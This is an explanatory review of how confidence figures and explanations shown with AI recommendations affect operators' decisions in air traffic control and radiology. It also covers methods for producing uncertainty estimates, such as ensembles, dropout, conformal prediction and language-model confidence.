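# Uncertainty estimates and explanations shown with AI recommendations in safety-critical operations

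## What is shown with an AI recommendation, and to whom

Developers build AI systems to advise people in safety-critical operations, such as air traffic controllers, clinicians, plant operators and people in charge of vehicles. The system recommends an action or an answer, and the person has to accept, reject or check it, often within seconds or minutes. Designers can show more information with the recommendation, usually how likely it is to be right or some reasons for it. Researchers have run many experiments on whether either one helps people tell good advice from bad.

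When two aircraft are converging at the same altitude, the tools in service show the controller which aircraft are in conflict but don't suggest a solution, according to *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024). A more ambitious tool also proposes a solution, such as a left turn of 15 degrees for one aircraft.

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested a tool that advises air traffic controllers on how to keep two aircraft apart. They ran it in simulation with 34 controllers, 32 of whom gave usable data. The simplest version showed a line along the advised heading. Another version added a diagram with red zones over the headings that would bring the aircraft too close to the other one. The fullest version also gave a written reason, including how far apart the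 two aircraft would be at their closest point. The controller could accept the advised turn, adjust it by a few degrees, send the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. In one of the two simulations, the controller could also reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft.

Hurter and colleagues showed their tool to 21 experienced and student controllers. It used a genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidate solutions over repeated rounds by mostly keeping the better ones, then altering and recombining them. The algorithm scored candidates on conflict duration, route length and the number of turns the controller would have to order. One display showed only the winning solution. A second laid a map over it, green where the search had found safe paths and red where it had found conflicts. In one situation, the map showed that two flights had to turn left, how long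 each turn could be delayed while staying in the green area, and that a third flight could continue straight. A third display, a storyboard, showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution" for a controller who didn't act right away.

None of these six displays showed the controller how likely the turn was to work. A designer could add "90%", the word "likely" or an amber border. Another option is a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a stated rate. For a chest X-ray, the list might be "pneumonia or heart failure", produced by a method with 95% coverage, meaning that its lists include the true diagnosis in 95% of cases.

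The controller in this example is the operator, the person who must accept, reject or check a recommendation and act on it. The recommendation is what the system proposes, which is a turn in this example but could be a diagnosis or a plant shutdown in other settings.

### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is any statement, in numbers, words or colour, of how likely a particular recommendation is to be right. It needs a clear definition of "right". For the turn, the obvious definition is that the aircraft keep the required separation, which Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, give as 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet. Radar can show whether they did. But controllers want more from a good instruction than separation. Procter and colleagues had controllers watch two experimental agents direct simulated traffic for Project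 Bluebird, a British project that includes the air traffic company NATS. The controllers faulted one agent for over-controlling, because it kept an aircraft on ordered headings when the aircraft could have gone back to its own navigation. A 90% confidence figure for keeping separation would not have addressed that complaint.

Confidence figures are calibrated when they match observed frequencies. If the figures are calibrated, about 90 of every 100 turns shown with 90% confidence keep the aircraft apart. Checking this takes a long run of cases. Even calibrated figures may not be useful. A system that is right 90% of the time and shows 90% beside every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but the figure doesn't help the operator tell which recommendations are wrong. Many systems aren't calibrated at all. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with a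 computer, cites a 2017 finding that modern neural networks often attach high confidence to wrong predictions.

Researchers usually divide the uncertainty behind such a figure into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic, which literally mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge" (*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2024). Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the situation, such as a gust of wind during the turn, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, for example about how an aircraft will turn if its type is rare in the training data.

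Real sources of uncertainty don't always sort so neatly, and the mass of an aircraft is a good example. The controller doesn't know it. In the standard performance model that Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026), in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, start from, and leaving out a temperature correction,

rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed × f ÷ (mass × g)

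where g is gravitational acceleration and f reflects how the aircraft splits its energy between climbing and speeding up. With everything else held fixed, an aircraft 10% heavier climbs about 9% more slowly. The three researchers class the unknown mass as epistemic. Yet no number of past flights will reveal how heavily the airline has loaded this one. Watching this particular aircraft does help: a radar return arrives about every six seconds, and their method uses each return to give more weight to the candidate climb models that fit it.

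*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that some uncertainty is not due to chance and cannot be removed by any amount of the usual data, but can be removed by a single observation obtained in another way. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) summarises one reply, that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" only make sense relative to what one is allowed to change, such as the amount of data, the measurements or the model. On that view, the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another. It is probably more useful for a display designer to know what would reduce the uncertainty in time, which could be a few more radar returns, a question to the pilot, or nothing the operator can do.

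### Explanations

An explanation is information about why the system gave a recommendation. Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that contributed most to the output. On a medical image, it usually takes the form of a heatmap that is brighter where the pixels contributed more. The green and red map that Hurter and colleagues drew is also a heatmap, but it shows where the search found safe paths, not which inputs mattered. The Project Bluebird display is closer to feature attribution because it circles the "relevant aircraft", those that constrain the agent's plan for a given flight.

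An explanation by similar cases shows past examples beside the current one, such as earlier scans that the model treats as similar, with their confirmed diagnoses. A counterfactual explanation describes what would differ if some condition changed. The "limit solution" in the storyboard is counterfactual because it shows what the controller would have to do after a delay.

A written rationale can be as short as a phrase. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests changes to a hospital ward's shift plan, each with a phrase such as "reduction of overstaffing", and the planner accepts or declines them one at a time. The tool scores plans by adding up penalties and takes the phrase from the penalty that the change reduces most, so the stated reason comes directly from the calculation. A rationale that a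 language model writes may have no such link to how the system reached its answer. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) notes, in discussing air traffic agents, that European aviation safety guidance treats the validity of explanations as a separate objective.

All of these are local explanations, which concern one case, whereas a global explanation concerns the system as a whole. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 clinical studies, classifies information about a model's architecture and overall performance as global, and information about a particular decision or patient as local. An operator can study a global explanation in training but has to read a local one while the aircraft are converging.

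Human factors researchers often speak of transparency instead: how much of a system's goals, reasoning and projected outcomes the display shows. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, divided it into three levels. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, has an operator receive:

- **Level 1:** the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions;
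- **Level 2:** the reasoning behind those actions, and the constraints the agent took into account;
- **Level 3:** the agent's projection of what will happen, with the likelihood of success or failure and any uncertainty about the projection.

The model draws on an older account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and then projects what comes next. Each of these stages builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues don't require this of their levels. They suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. A later paper, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, extends the model to two-way transparency between human and agent.

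In Westin and colleagues' simulation, the heading line belongs to level 1, the red zones roughly to level 2 and the predicted passing distance to level 3. A confidence figure also belongs to level 3, while most explanations belong to level 2. "More transparency" can therefore mean adding quite different things to a screen, and an experiment that adds several at once can't show which one changed the result.

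### Four possible outcomes

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts it or rejects it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Hit | Underreliance (a miss) |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance (a false alarm) | Correct rejection |

Chen and colleagues use the terms in brackets, which come from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how people tell a signal from noise. Earlier automation researchers called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Chen and colleagues also list a case that the four cells do not show separately, in which the operator rightly rejects bad advice but then makes a different mistake.

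The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects. Both are needed to judge how well the operator uses the system. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An operator who accepts all of them has 90 good outcomes and a hit rate of 100%, but a correct rejection rate of zero, because the 10 wrong recommendations were accepted too. Someone who looked only at how often the operator agreed with the system would miss this and think the two were working together very well.

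*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may have to use a system they distrust. Under the definition the paper adopts, reliance is appropriate when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Automation bias, a tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, makes appropriate reliance less likely. It can lead an operator to follow the system despite signs that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

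### What sets these operations apart

Missed hazards and false alarms both do harm, but rarely to the same degree. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) advises plant operators to trigger a safety barrier when a prediction is highly uncertain. Contradictory advice is also dangerous. In the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, the controller's instructions conflicted with those of the cockpit collision-avoidance system. *AIRHILT* (2025), which presents a testbed for detecting aviation conflicts, repeats the lesson that the cockpit system must take precedence.

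People using AI in these fields often have little time to decide, but some uses allow more. On September 21, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of a tool called SMART around Washington, D.C. It helps staff consider schedule and route changes hours or days ahead, and they must review its recommendations, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the tool as a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A controller with two aircraft converging has far less time. In London's en route airspace, one tactical controller normally handles each active group of sectors, often with support from a planning controller, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and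 colleagues, 2026).

The operators are trained staff. Those in the Westin simulations had 4 to 36 years of experience, and people with that background can often work out their own solution to compare with the machine's. Much of the general research on reliance tests novices instead, as did 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

Failures are rare, at least in a system good enough to deploy, so an operator gets little practice at catching them. The situations most likely to cause them can also be rare. Pepper, Keane and colleagues mention radio failures, airspace incursions and climb rates that are improbable but plausible.

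Operators may also learn the outcome late or never. If the controller rejects the advised turn and orders a different one, nobody finds out whether the first would have worked. A doctor who sends a patient home against the system's advice may not hear what happened to the patient. Unless someone later tells operators what the right answer was (outcome feedback), their experience is a poor guide to when to trust the system.

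### What designers hope for

Confidence figures are meant to help operators judge when to doubt a recommendation. A controller might check a recommended turn marked 60% but accept one marked 99% without checking. Explanations are meant to let operators see why the system recommends something, so that they can catch faulty reasoning. Controllers did this in the Project Bluebird sessions. One agent marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one might catch up with a slower one. The controllers saw a closing speed of 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing", and judged the agent overcautious.

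Uncertainty estimates and explanations may both make wrong advice more persuasive. A system can show 95% certainty next to a wrong recommendation, and a plausible reason is about as easy to write for a bad turn as for a good one. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept more incorrect advice in some clinical studies and helped in others. Only two of their 45 studies tested showing the system's certainty. If an estimate or explanation makes operators accept more advice regardless of whether it is correct, correct acceptances and overreliance both increase. If the system is usually right, average accuracy could then improve even though operators catch fewer of its mistakes.

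## How a confidence figure should change an operator's decision

A confidence figure is useful only if some value of it would lead the operator to act differently. If a controller should order the advised turn whether the figure is 60% or 99%, the figure can't improve the outcome, however well calibrated it is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of information as the expected loss from the best decision without it minus the expected loss from the best decisions with it. This value can easily be zero, but it is never negative for someone who uses the information perfectly, because that person can always ignore it.

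### When the operator can check

Suppose the operator can accept a recommendation or check it first. Accepting wrong advice costs L. Checking costs c, mostly in time and attention, and for now let it always reveal the right answer. If the recommendation is right with probability p, accepting it costs (1 − p)L on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper than checking when

(1 − p)L < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c/L.

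Users of weather forecasts can apply the same rule by taking a precaution when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

If L = 20 and c = 5, in the same unit, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Suppose half of the system's recommendations are 90% reliable, the other half are 60% reliable, and the confidence figures show this correctly.

| Average cost per decision | Advice marked 90% | Advice marked 60% | All advice |
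|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Check everything | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept at 90%, check at 60% | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

The figure saves 1.5 per decision, but only because 90% and 60% fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the loss from a wrong decision were 100 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.95 and the operator should check everything. If the loss were 10, the threshold would be 0.5 and the operator should accept everything. In both cases the figures would be useless, even though they are calibrated, because they would not change what the operator should do. So a designer needs at least rough values for L and c before deciding whether to show a figure, and c may change during the task. A check that is easy when two aircraft are five minutes apart may be impossible when they are 30 seconds apart.

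Now suppose that advice marked 90% is right only 70% of the time. Accepting it costs 6 on average, and trusting the figure costs 5.5 per decision overall, which is worse than the cost of 5 for ignoring the figure and checking everything. If the advice were right 80% of the time, using the figure would cost 4.5, because accepting that advice would still be better than checking it.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who misses some errors when checking and has to redo the task after finding one. Adding both features to the rule above gives a threshold of 1 − c/(s(L − r)), where s is the share of wrong recommendations that a check catches and r is the cost of correcting one. If checks catch 60% of errors and r is zero, the threshold in the example drops from 0.75 to 0.58. The operator should then accept even the advice marked 60%, so the figure again makes no difference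 to the decision. In the paper's own model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can also abruptly switch the best policy from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked, or to not using the AI.

In this example, an operator who uses the confidence figure saves 1.5 overall by doing half as much checking, but accepts wrong advice in 5% of decisions. An operator who checks everything makes no mistakes. A hospital that counts errors but not its doctors' time would therefore conclude that the figure had made things worse.

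Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study this gap for a perfectly rational user who receives advice and then decides how much more information to gather. They measure only the quality of the final decision, not the cost of gathering information. They prove that with two possible states of the world, advice never lowers average quality if the cost of a check depends on how much uncertainty it removes. (The flat price c in the worked example doesn't meet this condition, which is why the 5% could arise.) With three states, advice can lower quality even under that condition. Their example is a treatment that helps low-risk patients a little and severely ill patients a lot, but harms a third group. Without advice, the clinician gathers diagnostic information before deciding. Advice can make the clinician sure enough to skip that step, even though the information would have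 improved the decision.

### When there is no time to check

An operator facing a deadline may not have time to check the advice. Suppose the operator must choose between two actions, such as turning an aircraft left or right, and either mistake would be equally harmful. An operator who knows nothing else about the situation should follow any advice that is more likely right than wrong. The confidence figure therefore doesn't change the decision, whether it is 60% or 90%.

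A confidence figure can change the decision when one kind of error is worse than the other. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) estimated from radiologists' choices that the radiologists considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding. At that ratio, a patient should get treatment or follow-up whenever the probability of disease exceeds one-third. If an AI answers "no disease" with 90% confidence, the 10% probability of disease is too low to act on. If its confidence is only 60%, the probability of disease is 40%, which is above the threshold, so the radiologist should go against the AI's answer.

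The figure also matters if operators have some judgement of their own, as trained staff do. Let the operator's judgement be right 80% of the time, independently of the AI, and let the two disagree. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the AI is right are

p/(1 − p) × (1 − h)/h,

where h is the operator's own accuracy. When the AI shows 90%, the odds are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. When it shows 60%, they are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, a probability of 0.27. The operator should give way in the first case and overrule the AI in the second. More generally, the operator should side with whichever of the two is more reliable on the case at hand.

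Used like this, the figure raises accuracy from 80% to 85%. Without it, an operator would know only that the AI is right 75% of the time on average and would do best to ignore the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a more general result by Peng and colleagues that a person and an AI together usually cannot do better than the better of the two alone if the rule for combining them uses only their overall accuracy.

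A confidence figure can improve an operator's decisions only if the operator is more accurate than the AI in some cases. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people relied more on an AI when it showed high confidence, but their accuracy didn't improve. They rarely disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, and when its confidence was low, their own answers were no better than the AI's.

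If there is time to check, the operator's own view can reverse both original decisions. Advice marked 90% now needs a check if the operator disagrees with it, because its probability of being right falls to 0.69, below the threshold of 0.75. If the operator agrees with advice marked 60%, the probability rises to 0.86 and the advice no longer needs a check.

### Shared evidence

All of this assumes that the operator and the AI make their mistakes independently. When they do, agreement between them can be very informative. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83.1% chance.

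The operator's errors and the AI's are often not independent, because both work from the same data. A radiologist and an image classifier both use the X-ray, and a controller and a conflict-resolution tool may both use the same radar returns. A poor image can mislead both. Suppose the operator is still right 80% of the time overall on advice marked 90%, but only 50% of the time when that advice is wrong. When the operator and the AI agree, the chance that both are wrong is then about 6%. An operator who assumed independence would estimate it at 3%.

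Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who treats the AI's opinion as independent counts those shared cues twice. In their model, the AI helps such a person if the overlap is below one-half. Above one-half, the AI makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without it, unless it is accurate enough. More data of the same kind makes the AI more accurate but leaves the overlap about the same. This is a mathematical result about an idealised person, though, and the size of the overlap in real operations is mostly unknown.

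### An experiment with radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested how professionals combine an AI's probabilities with their own information. In their study, 227 radiologists, most recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and received only the image. It gave a probability for each condition, which served as both its answer and its confidence figure.

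Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers used three versions of the experiment, partly to rule out effects of memory:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, 15 under each condition;
- 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient;
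- 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

For each condition, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

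The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, was 0.85. Statistically combining its probabilities with the radiologists' raised the AUC to 0.88.

The radiologists didn't get that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their own estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but on average their answers came no closer to the specialists'. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced the average gap between their answers and the specialists' by 4.0%. The AI also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

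The average effect was zero because the benefits and harms cancelled out. Seeing the AI's probability helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident, correctly or not, that the condition was absent. Seeing the probability would not harm a perfect reasoner on average, whatever range it fell in, so the radiologists must have been combining the information wrongly.

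To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (radiologist's own log odds).

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts as evidence only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own information. The estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. In the earlier example, an operator with 80% accuracy disagrees with an AI showing 90% confidence. With these weights, the operator would put the probability that the AI is right at 0.34 instead of 0.69 and would wrongly overrule it.

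Underweighting can't explain the harm by itself, because someone who adjusts a belief too little, but in the right direction, still ends up better informed. The radiologists also made a second error, treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, which can move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and the AI shows 30%. That may be well above the usual rate of the disease, so it looks like further evidence of disease. But if the AI normally shows 60% for X-rays with such a shadow, 30% should make the radiologist less worried.

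This account fits the data better than the alternatives the researchers tried. In 22.5% of assessments, the correct update and the update that assumes independence pointed in opposite directions. In those cases, seeing the AI's probability widened the gap between the assessment and the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on average, compared with a typical gap of 0.22. A perfect reasoner would have narrowed it by 0.085. In another 25.1% of assessments, where the model predicted a benefit, the gap shrank by 0.095.

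### Dividing the work

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read which cases, counting radiologists' time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would work with the AI far more often. They conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

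That conclusion holds only if the mistakes continue. The radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output before they began, but the study didn't test whether longer training or experience would correct the mistakes. The conclusion also assumes that the AI may decide some cases alone, which isn't an option where a person has to approve every action. Hiding uncertain predictions might still be possible there, but operators could learn that a blank display means a hard case, and the calculation doesn't account for how they would react.

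*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a later experiment with a more favourable result for showing the figure. Members of the public judged whether statements were true, and an AI supplied calibrated probabilities. When people made every decision, seeing the probabilities raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Accuracy rose further when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, to 74.9% if people saw the probability on the remaining cases and 74.7% if they didn't. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement added something. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had copied its answer.

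Their answers correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.200 for false statements and 0.133 for true ones), which may be why the confidence figure did less harm than in radiology.

These people also underused the AI, but for a different reason. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky attributed it almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements participants rated as definitely true, 16% were false. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found a similar shortfall in another task. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the value the available information could have given, while people's decisions held about 15% without the AI and only about 30% with it.

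Overconfident operators may need to learn how often they are wrong, while operators who count shared evidence twice need to know what information the AI has that they don't. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training people to reason better about probabilities, or training AI systems to focus on information their users aren't already using. Amin and colleagues also recommend the second approach. An AI trained that way might be less accurate on its own than one trained only for accuracy, but its confidence figure would give the operator more reason to change a decision.

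## Producing the uncertainty estimate

A designer who wants to show 90% beside a recommendation needs some way to calculate it. Most classifiers already produce a number that looks suitable. A neural network that reads chest X-rays ends with a raw score for each diagnosis, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a diagnosis = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all diagnoses.

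Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network calculates these probabilities anyway, so they require no extra computation. They mostly capture aleatoric uncertainty. If half of the training X-rays with a certain kind of shadow showed pneumonia, a well-trained network gives a similar X-ray about a 50% probability of pneumonia. They capture epistemic uncertainty poorly, because the formula divides 100% among the listed diagnoses even if the image shows a knee.

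Guo and colleagues proposed a simple correction, temperature scaling, in 2017. The developer divides every score by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that the probabilities best fit labelled cases that weren't used in training. With a temperature of 2, the scores above become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and the extra computing is negligible. But every case gets the same correction, familiar or not. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of these methods, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that a corrected network can still give wrong answers high probabilities when conditions change, and that newer networks often need less correction than those of 2017.

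### Ensembles and dropout

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing several networks. The developer trains perhaps five on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and averages their predictions. If all five give pneumonia a 50% probability, the image itself is probably ambiguous. If some give 99% and others 1%, the average may also be near 50%, but the disagreement means the training data were not enough to determine how to read this kind of image.

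For a quantity, each network predicts a value and a variance (the square of the standard deviation). The total variance is then

average of the networks' variances + variance of their predicted values.

The average of the networks' predicted variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between their predictions represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five networks predict that an aircraft will climb at 1,800, 1,900, 2,000, 2,100 and 2,200 feet per minute, each with a standard deviation of 100. The average predicted variance is 10,000 and the variance between the predictions is 20,000. The total variance is 30,000, a standard deviation of about 173 feet per minute. Two-thirds of the variance is epistemic, so training the networks on data from more flights might reduce it.

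Five networks need five times the training, storage and computing of one, although they can run in parallel to save time. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, using more than five brings diminishing returns. Because the networks learned from the same data, they can also make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look certain.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which stops it from depending too heavily on any one part. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving dropout on during use and running the same input many times. The spread of the results estimates epistemic uncertainty. Drawing 30 samples takes 30 passes through the network for each recommendation. The samples also all come from variants of one network, so they tend to differ too little on unfamiliar inputs.

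Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but recent engineering comparisons are more mixed. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks against Monte Carlo dropout at predicting how a car's bumper beam behaves in a crash. The ensemble had a smaller average error (2.89% against 4.50%), but its intervals contained the true value less than half as often as they should have. The dropout intervals contained all the true values, and training took about a tenth of the computation. This result doesn't clearly favor dropout, because intervals can also reach full coverage by being too wide, and the test involved one component with two design variables.

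In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues ran a larger comparison at the chip company NVIDIA. They trained models to predict the air pressure and friction on the surface of cars with one body style, then tested them on that style and two others. A five-network ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a Gaussian process (explained below) all tended to give higher uncertainty estimates where their errors were larger. But the predicted standard deviations didn't match the size of the actual errors, so the researchers multiplied them by a constant, which they calculated from 100 separate cars. This brought coverage close to its target for new cars of the style used in training. No method was best on every dataset and measure.

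They also point out that simply adding up the uncertainty at each point doesn't give the uncertainty in the final quantity. Drag depends on pressure over the whole car, and errors at neighbouring points are often correlated. With an ensemble, one can calculate drag separately from each network's complete prediction and measure the spread of the results. The same approach should suit an air traffic tool that predicts how close two aircraft will come, since that distance depends on the whole of both trajectories.

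### Gaussian processes and other single-pass methods

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. Its predicted range is narrow near the training examples and widens away from them, so it captures epistemic uncertainty directly. A separate noise term covers the aleatoric part. A Gaussian process needs only one pass per prediction, but the computation for exact training grows with the cube of the number of examples, so doubling the data takes eight times the computation. Large datasets therefore require approximations. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends plain Gaussian processes for smooth quantities that depend on no more than about 10 to 20 inputs, and ensembles or dropout for problems with many more.

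Other methods put a similar distance check on top of a neural network. Gillis and Trappenberg report that one of them, SNGP (2022), matches a deep ensemble on calibration and on spotting unfamiliar inputs, with little more computation than a single pass. That would suit an alarm that must respond at once. But Tangsali and colleagues explain that such a check can fail because it measures distance on features the network has learned. If those features make a strange input look like a familiar one, the uncertainty doesn't rise.

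### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list or an interval with a chosen coverage. It works with any model and adds almost no computing time.

Suppose a hospital has 99 X-rays with known diagnoses, none of them used to train the model, and wants lists of possible diagnoses that include the right one 90% of the time.

1. For each X-ray, calculate a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
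2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The general rule for n cases and an error rate of α is to take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient with 55% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and less than 15% for everything else gets the list "pneumonia or heart failure".

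The proof only involves counting. The new patient's true diagnosis has a score, although nobody knows it yet, and the list contains that diagnosis exactly when its score is at or below the threshold. If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 old cases and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It is at or below the threshold when it takes one of the first 90 places, so the probability that the list contains the true diagnosis is 90/100.

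More generally, average coverage is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% for 99 cases. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, prove bounds of this form for a related method. Coverage in the example is exactly 90% because 100 × 0.9 is a whole number. With 95 cases, the position would round up from 86.4 to 87, and coverage would be 87/96, or 90.6%. Ties can raise coverage further.

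The 90% coverage is an average over the different sets of 99 cases the hospital might have collected. With any one set, long-run coverage would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%. With 999 cases, it would typically be within about 1 point.

Cases are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change how probable they are. Patients drawn at random from the same hospital meet this condition. Ninety-nine radar returns from one flight and a hundredth from another do not, because returns from the same flight resemble each other. A new scanner can also break the condition. Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average, and the rate may be lower for some groups of patients.

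The proof doesn't require the model to be good. A poor model also reaches 90%, but with long lists that may be of little use to a doctor. The method doesn't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

In 2019, Romano and colleagues introduced a version for quantities that starts with a model trained to predict a low and a high percentile. The score is how far the true value falls outside that range, and is negative if the value falls inside. If the model predicts a climb rate between 1,700 and 2,300 feet per minute and the threshold is 50, the final interval is 1,650 to 2,350. Intervals can vary in width because the model can predict a wider range for a less predictable flight.

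### Confidence from language models

A language model that writes advice has no single output probability that the advice is right, so this has to be estimated. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, groups 27 estimation methods into three families, based on token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a confidence figure that the model states in words. Another option is to compare different models. Researchers often judge these methods by AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

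**Token probabilities.** Language models write in small pieces of text called tokens and calculate a probability for each possible next one. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested a measure based only on the first token of the answer, with three small models answering factual questions. The measure needs only one answer, and its average AUC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among repeated answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. However, a token's probability partly reflects wording, since the model divides probability between synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

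**Agreement among repeated answers.** The developer asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and counts how often the most common answer appears. This method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate computer science students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those results. For a smaller model that reasoned step by step, the most common answer was wrong in 28% of results with that level of agreement.

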